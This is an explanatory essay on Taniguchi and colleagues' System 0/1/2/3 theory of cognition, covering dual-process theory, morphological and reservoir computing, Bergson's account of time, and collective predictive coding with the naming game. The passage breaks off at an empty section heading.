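# The System 0/1/2/3 theory of cognition proposed by Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues

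## What is the System 0/1/2/3 theory, and what does it add to fast and slow thinking?

The System 0/1/2/3 theory divides human cognition into four layers, from the mechanics of the body to the language and customs of a whole society. Tadahiro Taniguchi, a roboticist at Kyoto University, and five co-authors from robotics, machine learning and philosophy posted it as a preprint in March 2025. The journal *Artificial Life* published it later that year (volume 31, number 4, pages 465–496). Taniguchi works on symbol emergence in robotics, a field in which researchers build robots and simulated agents that form categories and shared words from their own sensory experience and their interactions with one another.

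The two middle layers come from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds, fast and intuitive (System 1) and slow and deliberate (System 2). A shopper who sees a 100-dollar coat at half price knows the new price without trying to work it out. If the coat costs 86 dollars and the discount is 35 per cent, the shopper has to stop and calculate. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, the psychologist Wim De Neys traces the idea of two types of thinking back to antiquity. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the numbered labels in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman popularized them in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

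Taniguchi and colleagues think this picture omits the body and collective intelligence. Much skilled behaviour comes from the way limbs and materials move, and people think with the help of a language that no individual made. They also think two speeds are too few for processes that range from a muscle absorbing a shock to a vocabulary changing over generations. So they add System 0 below System 1 and System 3 above System 2.

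They also draw on ideas from neuroscience and machine learning. Predictive coding is the theory that a brain perceives and learns by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors. Someone who expects a carton to be full when it is empty will jerk it upwards, then correct the prediction and lift it more gently next time. Free energy measures how badly a model and its current beliefs account for observations, so lower is better. It rises when the beliefs predict the observations poorly or differ greatly from the model's prior expectations. A world model is an agent's internal model of how its surroundings behave, which it uses to predict and plan. All three ideas began as accounts of a single agent. The theory takes the ambitious step of applying predictive coding and free energy to a group.

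### The four systems at a market

System 0 is adaptive behaviour produced by the physical interaction of body and environment, without neural or digital processing. When a woman walks to a street market to buy fish, her legs swing forward partly under their own weight. If her heel lands on a loose stone, the muscles around her ankle give and push back before a nerve reflex could respond, which physiologists call a preflex. Taniguchi and colleagues' standard example is the passive dynamic walker, a machine that walks down a slope without a motor or computer. This is called morphological computation, in which a body's shape and materials do work that a brain or controller would otherwise have to do.

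At the market she uses System 1 to make her way through the crowd, recognise her usual stall and feel at once that the price is too high. She then uses System 2 to consider whether two small fish would feed four people and to compare their cost with that of one large one.

When she makes an offer, she relies on a word for the fish, numbers, a currency and the custom of haggling. Neither she nor the trader invented any of these. System 3 is the collective process by which a group forms and revises language, norms and institutions. Taniguchi and colleagues suggest that "super-cognitive" may be a better word for it than "cognitive", since it is the group that adapts. Their formal account of how the group adapts is a hypothesis called collective predictive coding.

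The layers also act on one another. System 1 uses the results of System 0 for recognition, control and learning, and System 3 works back on the two individual systems: the woman's quick sense that a price is unfair comes from a life spent among people who haggle. In compact form, the authors characterise the systems like this:

| | System 0 | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
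| Timescale | Super fast | Fast | Slow | Super slow |
| Model | Physical and dynamical systems | World model | Language model | Emergent symbol system |
| Representation | None yet (pre-representational) | Implicit | Internal | External |
| Consciousness | Non-conscious | Subconscious | Conscious | Supra-conscious |
| Language | Non-linguistic | Sub-linguistic | Pre-linguistic (inner speech) | Linguistic (outer speech) |
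| Scope of interaction | Physical | Individual | Personal | Social |

Among these entries, "individual" refers to direct dealings with the surroundings, while "personal" covers inner processes, emotional ties and meaningful relationships with others. System 1's implicit representations correspond to tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and System 2's internal representations correspond to knowledge that a person can make explicit. The pairing of System 1 with world models and System 2 with language models reflects recent AI research more than psychology.

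The timescales are relative, and "super slow" is a slightly misleading label, since a haggle at a market is over in a minute. Taniguchi and colleagues address this by comparing a group to a neural network, in which long-term changes to the parameters are learning and short-term adjustments are inference. For a group, they say, the long-term change is the emergence of symbols and the short-term one is communication. On that reading, both the haggle and the slow drift of the market's vocabulary belong to System 3, but only the drift is super slow.

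### Two speeds in one network

For the individual mind the authors draw on a line of robotics research that puts fast and slow processes into a single recurrent neural network, that is, a network whose activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next. Yamashita and Tani (2008), in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, introduced the design, which goes by the name of multiple timescale recurrent neural network, or MTRNN. All its units obey the same rule. *Toward Abstraction from Multi-modal Data* (2017) gives that rule in step-by-step form:

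$$u_{i,t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{\tau_i}\right)u_{i,t} + \frac{1}{\tau_i}\sum_{j} w_{i,j}\,x_{j,t}$$

Here $u_{i,t}$ is the internal state of unit $i$ at step $t$, $x_{j,t}$ is the activity of unit $j$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$. The new state mixes the old state with the current input, in proportions set by the time constant $\tau_i$.

Yamashita and Tani gave their fast units a time constant of 5 and their slow units one of 70. At each step, a fast unit keeps 80 per cent of its old state and takes 20 per cent from its input, while a slow unit keeps about 98.6 per cent and takes 1.4. If the total input jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the fast unit covers 67 per cent of the distance in five steps. The slow unit covers only 7 per cent in that time and needs 78 steps to get as far. Each step in the experiment lasted 150 milliseconds, so the fast unit takes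 three quarters of a second and the slow unit nearly twelve seconds. An input that rises and falls within a second therefore changes the fast unit's state considerably but barely affects the slow unit's.

The network controlled a small humanoid robot with a cube in front of it. The robot had to reproduce five behaviours, including lifting the cube up and down three times, sliding it left and right, and clapping. An experimenter guided the robot's arms through each behaviour, and the network learned to predict the next joint angles and the next view of the cube. The robot's success rate averaged 99 per cent over five training runs.

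The fast and slow units took on different roles. The fast units repeated the same pattern with every lift, and the pattern shifted when the cube was in a different place. The slow units changed gradually, hardly varied with the cube's position, and seemed to drive the switch from one movement to the next. Yamashita and Tani then taught the robot new sequences while letting only the slow units' connections change, and it combined its old movements in a new order. When both groups had the same time constant, the learning error was significantly higher, and the gap seemed much larger for the new sequences. The researchers had encouraged the division of roles by using the slow units' starting state to represent the goal and giving those units no direct connection to the senses. But they kept both arrangements when the time constants were equal, so the difference in speed does seem to have mattered.

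It is unclear how far this network models System 2. Lifting a cube and putting it back is skilled movement, and both layers of the network would probably count as System 1 on the conventional definitions. The task doesn't require the robot to imagine a course of action and reject it. *Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity* (2025) describes a later model that comes somewhat closer to System 2. Its network has 200 hidden neurons, 80 per cent of them fast (time constant 1) and 20 per cent slow (time constant 10), and learns a working-memory task in which the right response to a signal depends on the context.

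### The dispute over the two systems

Evans and Stanovich, two of dual-process theory's best-known defenders, also distinguish the two kinds of thinking by their use of working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate a few items at a time. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), they explained why they had both stopped using the terms "System 1" and "System 2", which Stanovich had coined. Some authors use the terms to mean two evolved minds in one head, while others mean little more than two styles of processing. The terms also suggest that exactly two systems exist, although "System 1" covers a whole set of them, from habits to specialised modules. Evans and Stanovich went back to the older terms "Type 1" and "Type 2", which name kinds of process without specifying how many systems carry them out.

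They define a Type 1 process as one that is autonomous and does not require working memory. A Type 2 process requires working memory and allows what they call cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes to be true. The woman at the market does this when she considers what the trader would do if she walked away. They treat the other familiar contrasts, including fast and slow, as correlates that often occur together but need not. They call it a fallacy to believe that fast processing must be Type 1. They also hold that both types can have conscious and nonconscious aspects.

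This is awkward for a theory that sorts its layers by timescale and gives each its own grade of consciousness. Suppose a practised accountant does in a second what takes a beginner a minute, and both hold the figures in working memory. Evans and Stanovich would put the two performances in the same class, so a time constant alone could not determine which class a performance belongs to.

Deliberation may also be more than one thing. In *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, De Neys identifies four functions: controlling, generating, and justifying responses, and regulation.

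Other psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that the supposed features of each type do not reliably occur together. Pennycook, De Neys, Evans and colleagues replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that a dual-process theory needs only a single dichotomy, not the whole list of features. This reply works for Evans and Stanovich, who specified the dichotomy their theory rests on. It is a weaker defense of the System 0/1/2/3 table, which is a list of features. In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, De Neys argues that no good evidence yet decides between one process and two, and that the answer would be irrelevant for psychologists anyway.

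Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people choose between two stocks 60 times, on the advice of four experts with known track records. They told one group to decide quickly and intuitively and the other to take its time and reflect. The reflective group took longer (9.2 seconds against 5.6 on average) and chose the statistically best option more often (91 per cent against 87), but the mix of strategies did not differ detectably between the groups. A network model best described 59 per cent of participants. In this model, the pieces of evidence and the two options excite or inhibit one another until one option wins. It fitted choices, decision times and confidence under both instructions.

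Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, reached a similar result by comparing people rather than instructions. Among 249 participants, those who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers also made more rational choices, and the same model best explained the choices of both high and low scorers.

Glöckner helped develop the winning model. The tasks also showed all the evidence on screen at once and included nothing misleading, so a problem that has to be solved in stages might well produce different results. Forst and Glöckner acknowledge this, and do not conclude that intuition and deliberation are identical in general.

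Taniguchi and colleagues do not take a side in this dispute. They cite Evans and Stanovich but say they follow the conventional definitions of Systems 1 and 2, referring to Kahneman. This choice matters little for Systems 0 and 3, because one can ask what a body does through its own mechanics, and what a group does by forming a language, whether the mind runs on one kind of process or two. If the single-process view turned out to be right, Systems 1 and 2 would merge, leaving body, individual and society. The table would lose a column, and the theory could no longer pair one system with world models and the other with language models.

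Their own model of the individual mind, the MTRNN, would withstand the critics' objections quite well. Glöckner and Jekel call a dual-process model "integrated" if the same basic process handles intuition and deliberation with only gradual changes of parameter. The MTRNN does not quite fit this definition, because its fast and slow units are separate groups that run side by side. But both groups follow the same equation and differ mainly in the value of $\tau$, so the model is much closer to the critics' position than the labels "System 1" and "System 2" suggest.

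## In what sense do the body and long stretches of time belong to cognition?

System 0 involves no thinking, fast or slow. Taniguchi, Hirai and colleagues (2025), in *System 0/1/2/3*, call it "pre-cognitive" but also treat it as the foundation of cognition, for two reasons. First, they describe the body's mechanical work as computing (morphological computation). Second, they read the French philosopher Henri Bergson (1859–1941) as holding that a body's ready-made responses are a form of memory. Critics have attacked the claim about computation, but the theory could still hold without it. The theory depends more on Bergson's ideas, which are also the source of its account of time.

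### What a body can do without a computer

The passive dynamic walker needs only a gentle slope and a starting push to walk. The machine tips forward over the foot on the ground like an upside-down pendulum, while the other leg swings forward from the hip like an ordinary one. When the swinging leg lands, the legs swap roles. Each landing loses a little energy, which gravity replaces as the machine moves downhill. In *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017), Müller and Hoffmann attribute the walker's ability to the slope and to its build, mainly the lengths of its leg segments, the distribution of its mass and the shape of its feet. With a few motors and sensors and a reflex-like controller, such a machine can also walk on level ground while still using little energy.

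Taniguchi and colleagues' second robot example is an arm that puts a peg into a hole. A stiff arm easily jams the peg. Hamaya and colleagues fitted an arm with a soft wrist, which bends to adjust when the peg touches the hole, and divided the job into sub-tasks, each with a simple movement command. The robot learned the task efficiently because the wrist adjusted to the contact and only the simple commands had to be learned.

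The third robot is a bird with soft, flapping wings. In *Flapping‐Wing Dynamics as a Natural Detector of Wind Direction*, Tanaka, Yang and colleagues (2020) fitted flexible strain sensors to a wing and recorded how it bent in winds from different directions. (Kazutoshi Tanaka is also one of the theory's six authors.) A simple linear classifier could identify the wind's direction from these recordings about as accurately as from high-speed footage shot from a fixed position. The Institute of Science Tokyo reports that a different group later reached 99 per cent accuracy with seven strain gauges on a flapping wing. That group used a convolutional neural network, a far more capable classifier, so less of its accuracy can be attributed to the wing.

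The 2020 experiment relied on physical reservoir computing. The "reservoir" is a physical system that responds to its input in a complicated way, in this case the wing. *Haptic Perception via the Dynamics of Flexible Body* (2025) likens the body to a recurrent neural network whose weights stay fixed. Training affects only the final step, the readout, which multiplies each sensor's reading by a weight and adds up the results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots*, write it like this:

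$$O(t) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i\, s_i(t)$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at time $t$, $w_i$ is its weight, $w_0$ is a constant and $O(t)$ is the output. Linear regression finds the weights.

Such a simple readout can do a hard task only if the body responds nonlinearly and keeps a trace of recent input. Suppose gusts come from the left (−1) or the right (+1), and the task is to tell whether two successive gusts came from the same side. No weighted sum of the two numbers can separate matching pairs from mixed ones with a single threshold. Now let the gusts bend a flexible strip that still has half of its first bend when the second gust arrives, and let a sensor measure the size of the bend but not its direction. Two gusts from the same side give a reading of 1.5 and two from opposite sides give 0.5, so a threshold of 1 separates them.

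Wang and Li (2025), in *Embodied multi-modal sensing with a soft modular arm*, used the same approach to estimate an arm's bending angle and the weight and orientation of its load. A reservoir can also control movement. Wang and colleagues describe a four-legged robot with a flexible spine. The readout turns strains in the spine into commands for the legs, and the legs' movement strains the spine again. Changing only the readout weights switches the robot from trotting to bounding or turning.

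### Does the body compute?

The roboticist Matej Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, thinks "computation" is the wrong word here. He calls the walker "pure physics walking". In his view, it does not compute because nobody designed it to. If it did, everything would compute, including a stone rolling down a hill, and it would be trivial to say that a body computes.

Hoffmann argued this more fully in an earlier paper with the philosopher Vincent Müller. They use a test from Horsman and colleagues, on which a physical system acts as a computer when someone encodes a problem in its state, lets it run and decodes the answer, relying on a theory that guarantees in advance that the answer will be correct. The walker fails this test because its walking does not represent the answer to any problem. Müller and Hoffmann also reject the idea that the body takes over computation from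 the brain. A gecko can climb glass because its feet make very close contact with the surface. Without those feet it would fall off, however large its brain, so the feet cannot be doing a calculation that the brain would otherwise have to do.

The best reply comes from reservoir computing. Wang and colleagues use a test much like Horsman's, which requires ways to encode inputs, decode outputs and program what happens in between. Soft-bodied reservoirs pass, since an engineer can retrain the readout for a new task. Müller and Hoffmann had already accepted reservoirs as true computation, partly because simulated mass-spring networks could reproduce several mathematical oscillators. Hoffmann now adds that they remain demonstrators. This criticism of their usefulness is fair, since Wang and colleagues report problems with noise, repeatability and the number of sensors needed, and *Towards Effective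 Physical Reservoir Computing with a Pneumatic Soft Robot* (2026) points to a lack of formal study of design rules.

But this reply doesn't apply to the walker, which Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude from their definition. It also fits System 0 imperfectly, because System 0 excludes digital processing and a readout normally runs on a digital computer. According to Taniguchi and colleagues, System 1 uses what System 0 produces, so only the bending of the wing belongs to System 0.

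In *Morphological Cognition*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) evolved simulated soft robots to recognise handwritten digits without a readout or a controller. The robots were to answer by walking one way for a zero and the other way for a one. Each robot was a flat patchwork of up to 14 by 14 squares, with one possible position for each pixel of the 14-by-14 image. Some squares were passive, "muscle" squares swelled and shrank in a steady rhythm, and "sensor" squares grew or shrank with the brightness of their pixel. A digit therefore changed the robot's shape, which changed the direction in which the muscles carried it.

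The evolutionary algorithm ran for 30,000 generations and evaluated every design on two images, one of a 0 and one of a 1. Mertan and Cheney then discarded robots that exploited flaws in the simulator, picked ten of the rest at random and tested each on 1,000 new images. The robots averaged 76.57 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and seven scored above 80 per cent. A small neural network trained on the same two images needed about 17 hidden neurons to do as well.

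The results were much weaker with four digits. The robots averaged 57 to 62 per cent when they had to separate two digits from two others, and 59 to 72 per cent when they had to separate one digit from the other three. In the second task, a robot that always walked in the direction that was correct for the three digits would have scored 75 per cent, because the test used equal numbers of each digit.

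Still, the robots that tell zeros from ones are a good counterexample to the claim that bodies never compute. Mertan and Cheney selected their bodies for classifying images, and anyone can read the answer from the direction a robot travels. The robots are less programmable than a reservoir, since a new task requires a new body. They exist only in simulation, where the software sets the size of each sensor square directly from the matching pixel in the image.

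The walker therefore does not compute, although some bodies can. Taniguchi and colleagues could accept this with little change to their theory, because their definition of System 0 requires only adaptive behaviour that comes from physical interaction. Hoffmann himself says that a well-designed body plays a key role in generating behaviour and simplifying control. Müller and Hoffmann cite a study in which Rückert and Neumann simulated a four-link pendulum that had to keep its balance, varied its link lengths and joint stiffness, and trained a new controller for each version. Simple controllers were enough for some bodies, and the best body depended on the controller. The soft wrist shows the same effect in a real robot.

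If the body computed, the theory could easily justify calling System 0 part of cognition, because the body would belong there for the same reason as the brain. If the body doesn't compute, Taniguchi and colleagues need another reason, and Bergson gives them one.

### The body as memory

Bergson held that every process has its own duration. Sugar takes a certain time to dissolve in water, and someone waiting to drink it cannot hurry it along. Perceiving and acting take time too, so the present is a span of time. Taniguchi and colleagues, who include the Bergson scholar Yasushi Hirai, call this span the window of the present and put its limits at about 2 milliseconds and 3 to 5 seconds. Bergson cited the lower figure, and the upper one comes from psychologists. Plants grow too slowly, and fluorescent lights flicker too fast, for people to experience either process directly.

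These limits are rough. Most people see a steady light from older fluorescent tubes, which flicker 100 or 120 times a second, even though each cycle lasts 8 to 10 milliseconds, several times the supposed minimum. The lower limit probably varies from one sense to another.

Bergson also distinguished two kinds of memory. Motor memory is skill acquired through practice, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Pure memory preserves single experiences, such as the afternoon of the first attempt. Motor memory is quick but limited to what has proved useful, while pure memory keeps experiences that had no use at the time but may help in a new situation. On Hirai's reading, a thin present allows only automatic recognition, while a thick one gives access to pure memory and allows attentive recognition. Taniguchi and colleagues map automatic recognition onto System 1 and attentive recognition onto System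 2.

Taniguchi and colleagues then extend motor memory well beyond skills, defining it as optimization that takes place before the moment of action, through learning, evolution or changes to the surroundings. Bergson called this process canalization and compared it to a river carving a bed, which the water then follows without any choice being made. One of his examples was a wasp that paralyses a caterpillar by stinging its nine nerve centres in a precise order, without having to learn how. A path worn across a field similarly guides the people who cross it later. In society, norms and language formed by earlier generations guide action in the same way.

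On this view, a leg that swings forward by itself is a memory of sorts. Evolution (or an engineer, for the robot) has already adapted the leg for walking, so the walker need not do that work again. This is a better reason to include the body in cognition than the claim that the body computes, because it applies to both the walker and the wing. But it also risks including too much. Taniguchi and colleagues count the laws of physics as an extreme case of canalization, which would make the path of a stone rolling downhill canalized too. Canalization can distinguish what belongs to cognition only if the term is limited to channels formed by some process of adaptation. The body then belongs to cognition as a stored result of adaptation.

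In this theory, language extends the window of the present. Bergson wrote that "My present, at this moment, is the sentence I am pronouncing", and thought that attention could lengthen or shorten the present. Taniguchi and colleagues go further and suggest that conversation, written notes and other people's memories extend the window artificially. They compare the result to a shared working memory. This seems right about access to information but is less convincing about experience. A woman who reads yesterday's shopping list learns what she wanted yesterday, but she does not experience yesterday as part of her present.

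### Three axes of time

Taniguchi and colleagues warn against conflating three axes. The first consists of the layers within a single organism, with matter at the bottom, the window of the present in the middle and memory at the top. The second is the time a behaviour takes to form, which is thousands to millions of years for evolution and weeks to months for learning. The third is the thickness of the present, which they admit is not strictly a timescale.

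Their comparison table nevertheless runs from "super fast" for System 0 to "super slow" for System 3, without giving any durations. Adding rough durations shows the difficulty. The first row below gives the length of a single episode, which is what "fast" and "slow" normally describe.

| | System 0 | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one episode | Milliseconds to about a second | Often under a second | Seconds to hours | Seconds for a short exchange |
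| Time to form | Up to millions of years | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Often generations |
| Window of the present | Thin | Thin | Thick | Extended |

The order from System 0 to System 3 fails at both ends if it is judged by how long a single episode lasts. Some bodily processes are fast, such as the preflex in a stumbling ankle. Electronics For You's *Bio-Inspired Wind Sensing Technology* gives the later flapping wing a rate of 12 beats a second, or about 83 milliseconds per beat. But a uniform leg one metre long, hanging freely from the hip, needs about 0.8 seconds to swing from back to front, and people recognise a face in less time than that. Müller and Hoffmann describe soft bodies of human size as "very slow and noisy" when used as computers. A haggle belongs to System 3 but may take only seconds, while one person may deliberate over a chess move for an hour.

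Ranking the systems by how long a behaviour takes to form gives yet another order. System 0 is the slowest, because evolution is slower than culture, and learning is the fastest. The layers within an organism can't be used to rank all four systems, because they don't include society.

Only the thickness of the present, meaning how much of the past a system can draw on while acting, keeps the systems in order, with Systems 0 and 1 tied. This is not a measure of speed. The row from "super fast" to "super slow" seems to come from switching measures partway along, with System 0 rated by how fast it acts and System 3 by how fast it forms. Taniguchi and colleagues themselves warn against confusing the two.

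### Newell's earlier scale

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence and cognitive science, published a scale of human action in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that avoids this problem. It uses one measure throughout, the time that an event takes. Kitajima, Toyota and Dinet (2021), in *How Resonance Works for Development and Propagation of Memes*, reproduce it:

| Band | Duration | Events |
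|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1 to 10 milliseconds | Activity of organelles, neurons and neural circuits |
| Cognitive | 0.1 to 10 seconds | Deliberate acts, operations, unit tasks |
| Rational | Minutes to hours | Longer tasks |
| Social | Days to months | Social activity |

On Newell's scale, a 0.8-second swing of the leg would fall within the cognitive band, and so would a quick exchange at a market stall. The scale separates events by duration even when the same person or group produces them. The System 0/1/2/3 theory instead groups a two-second exchange with a two-century change of vocabulary because both involve a group of people.

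The general idea of arranging human behaviour in bands of time, with society at the slow end, therefore predates the System 0/1/2/3 theory, as does the link to dual-process theory. Kitajima and colleagues had combined Newell's bands with Systems 1 and 2 and with an account of how behaviour spreads from person to person. In their model, System 1 works within about half a second of an event, while System 2 may start preparing for it months ahead.

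Taniguchi and colleagues depart most clearly from Newell in their treatment of the body. His lowest band begins inside the nervous system, with organelles and neurons, whereas theirs begins with limbs, muscles and the ground. They also add Bergson's window and his two kinds of memory to describe how people use the past as well as how long they take to act. At the top level, they propose that a group can itself adapt by a form of inference, which they set out in equations.

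## How could a whole society be said to think?

The case for System 3 starts with two people looking at the same thing and choosing a name for it. Each sees it from a different angle and neither has direct access to the other's thoughts, but the name they agree on can reflect what both saw. The collective predictive coding (CPC) hypothesis treats that choice as an inference the pair makes together. Taniguchi, who set out the hypothesis in *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (2024), extends it from pairs to societies and from names to language as a whole.

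### The shared sign as something to infer

The CPC model links a shared sign to what each agent privately perceives:

$$p(w, z_{1:N}, o_{1:N}) = p(w)\prod_{k=1}^{N} p(z_k \mid w)\,p(o_k \mid z_k)$$

Here $w$ is the shared sign, such as the word "mackerel"; $z_k$ is the private state of agent $k$, such as an impression of a striped fish; and $o_k$ is what that agent observes. The prior $p(w)$ is the probability of each sign before anyone observes anything. The term $p(z_k \mid w)$ is the probability of an impression when the sign applies, which amounts to what the word means to that agent. For example, one buyer may know mackerel by its stripes and another by its smell. The model runs from sign to observation, so inference works backward from everyone's observations to the sign that best accounts for them.

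Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, give the clearest version of the group's free energy. In slightly shortened notation, with $q$ for current beliefs, it is

$$F = -\sum_k \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(o_k \mid z_k)] + \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_k)\,\|\,p(z_k \mid w))\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q(w)\,\|\,p(w))$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The first term is prediction error, which is high when private states predict the observations badly. The second, individual regularization, is high when an agent's private state fits poorly with what the shared sign means to that agent. The third, collective regularization, is high when the group's beliefs about the sign differ from the prior.

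The System 0/1/2/3 paper leaves the prior out of the third term. Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science*, do the same and explain that the prior contributes only a constant. That is true if all signs are equally probable beforehand, but if some signs are more common than others, leaving out the prior overrates the rare ones.

They also interpret the third term as a pressure towards consistency among agents, but taken alone it has the opposite effect. Without the prior, it is lowest when the group considers every sign equally likely. The pressure to settle on a sign comes from the second term.

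Brains adapt by changing their connections. Taniguchi and colleagues argue that a group can also adapt by changing its signs, which they call semiotic plasticity. This is possible because signs are arbitrary. Nothing about a fish determines its name, so a community can split, merge or replace names as its needs change. If a poisonous lookalike of a familiar fish turns up at the market and the community gives it a separate name, buyers who have never seen the lookalike can still ask for the safe fish. People have to learn the new name, so semiotic plasticity still depends on changes in individual brains.

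### The naming game

No one in a real community can collect everybody's private impressions and calculate the best sign. The Metropolis-Hastings naming game (MHNG) gets round this by adapting the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game* (2023), by Inukai and colleagues, gives the steps for two agents:

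1. Both agents look at the same object, and each forms a private state from its own observation.
2. The speaker picks a sign at random, with probabilities that match its own beliefs about which sign fits.
3. The listener compares how probable its private state is under the proposed sign and under the sign it currently holds. It always accepts a sign that fits at least as well. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
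4. The listener adjusts what its signs mean to it, and the agents swap roles.

In this game, neither agent ever learns whether it was right, unlike in the signalling games common in research on artificial languages, where players receive a reward when they communicate successfully.

Suppose two signs, A and B, have equal priors. The listener's private state has probability 0.6 under A and 0.3 under B, so on its own evidence the listener would favour A by two to one. The speaker's private state has probability 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B, so the speaker proposes B 80 per cent of the time. A listener holding A accepts B with probability 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, while a listener holding B always accepts A.

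In each round, a listener holding A switches to B with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and one holding B switches to A with probability 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Switches to B are twice as likely, so in the long run the listener holds B two thirds of the time and A one third. Pooling the evidence directly gives A a score of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B a score of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which are the same proportions. The game reaches this result even though the agents exchange only signs. The speaker's evidence affects which signs are proposed and the listener's affects which are accepted, so each is counted once.

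This guarantee holds only while the private states and the meanings of the signs stay fixed, and it concerns only the sign that the listener holds. It does not ensure that both agents hold the same sign at any one moment. Inukai and colleagues extended the game to larger groups with a recursive procedure, but ordinary conversation in changing pairs lacks the same guarantee.

### Do people play it?

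*Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first human test. Ten pairs of people sat in separate rooms and looked at the same 15 coloured circles on their screens. Each person first sorted the circles into categories labelled A to E. The partners then took turns naming a circle with one of those letters, and the listener pressed a button to accept or reject the name. Listeners could re-sort the circles during the game. Each person made 45 decisions on a hard-to-sort set of colours and 45 on an easy set.

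The researchers used each person's categories and names to estimate $r$, the probability of accepting a name under the rules of the naming game, then fitted the person's actual acceptance rate as $ar + b$. Perfect agreement with the theory would give $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, while a listener who ignored the evidence would have $a = 0$. Across all participants, $a$ was 0.51 and $b$ was 0.48. The link between $r$ and actual acceptance was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but people accepted nearly half of the names that they should almost always refuse under the theory.

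The Metropolis–Hastings rule also predicted decisions better than four alternatives. One used a constant acceptance rate, one used only how well the proposed name fitted, one used a difference instead of the ratio, and one rounded every probability to 10 or 90 per cent. Results for individuals were more mixed. The rule predicted significantly better than the constant rate for 14 of the 20 participants, but the constant rate predicted better for four. On the easy colours, eight people showed no significant link between $r$ and their decisions, and seven of them seem to have accepted almost anything.

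If the listener in the worked example were this lenient, accepting names at the fitted rates, it would hold B about 75 per cent of the time, which is closer to the speaker's 80 per cent than to the correct 67. The average participant therefore behaved as if giving a partner's judgement too much weight relative to their own.

The instructions may have encouraged this, since the experimenters told participants to work together and said that sharing names was crucial. The experiment also tested only the listener's step. Okumura and colleagues conclude that people may form symbols through decentralized Bayesian inference, but such inference would also require speakers to propose names in proportion to their beliefs and both partners to update their categories properly.

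### Where the shared sign comes from

The naming game takes the existence of a shared sign for granted. In their 2026 paper, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa try to derive it from joint attention, the ability to attend to an object together with someone else, which children acquire before most of their vocabulary. Their starting point is that two people looking at one object have private states with a common cause. They measure the resulting connection with

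$$V(z_1, z_2) = \log \frac{p(z_1, z_2 \mid \text{same object})}{p(z_1)\,p(z_2)}$$

Suppose two shoppers visit a market that sells mackerel and herring in equal numbers, and each identifies a fish correctly nine times in ten. The probability that both think "mackerel" is 0.41 if they look at the same fish and 0.25 if they look at separate fish. $V$ is the logarithm of 0.41/0.25, or about 0.5. If one thinks "mackerel" and the other "herring", $V$ is about −1. The free energy of the pair is the sum of their individual free energies minus the expected value of $V$, so it falls when their private states fit together as two views of one fish, without a separate reward for agreement.

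The next step requires every object to belong to one of several categories. The joint distribution of the two private states is then a mixture with one component for each category, and the component's label can serve as the shared sign $w$. The CPC model also ignores whatever the two people's impressions have in common beyond the category. Both shoppers may notice, for example, that this mackerel is unusually large, but the word "mackerel" does not convey its size.

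The derivation also assumes that each agent's expectations already match how often it will make each observation. It is exact for two agents or for a group whose members all attend to one object. It does not explain how people come to know that they are attending together, or why they want to. Developmental psychologists such as Michael Tomasello treat this mutual awareness and the motivation to cooperate as central to joint attention.

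The paper tests the naming game in two simulations. In the first, two agents saw 256 objects of four kinds, and each agent had its own noisy two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional world. In the second, they saw ten scanned fruits and vegetables from different camera angles. In both simulations, the agents began with unrelated private names. In one control condition the listener accepted every name, in another the agents never communicated, and in a third a central program had access to both agents' private states.

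| | Match with true categories (simple objects) | Agreement on names (simple objects) | Match with true categories (images) | Agreement on names (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 93% |
| Accept every name | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 61% |
| No communication | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 11% |
| Central program | 0.91 | Shared by design | 0.84 | 99% |

For the category scores and the agreement score for simple objects, 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. The naming game recovered the categories about as well as the central program did, even though its agents exchanged only names. With the simple objects, agents that accepted every name did worse than agents that didn't communicate. Selective listening therefore matters a good deal, so the leniency of the human participants is more of a problem for the theory.

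In the image results, the collective regularization term was higher for the naming game (2.27) than for agents that accepted every name (1.95), and close to its maximum of 2.30 for ten equally likely signs. The naming game still had the lower total for the two regularization terms, because its signs fitted the private states better. Settling on a sign raises the collective term, and a better individual fit has to offset that increase.

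The design of both simulations favoured the theory. The number of available words equalled the number of true categories, each "kind" of fruit or vegetable was a single scanned object, and the agents were scored on images they had trained on. In a further simulation with up to 16 agents, those that played the naming game again did better than those that did not communicate, at every group size. But every agent started with category labels from the first one, so this simulation did not test whether a larger group can establish a common vocabulary from scratch.

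### Science as a case of System 3

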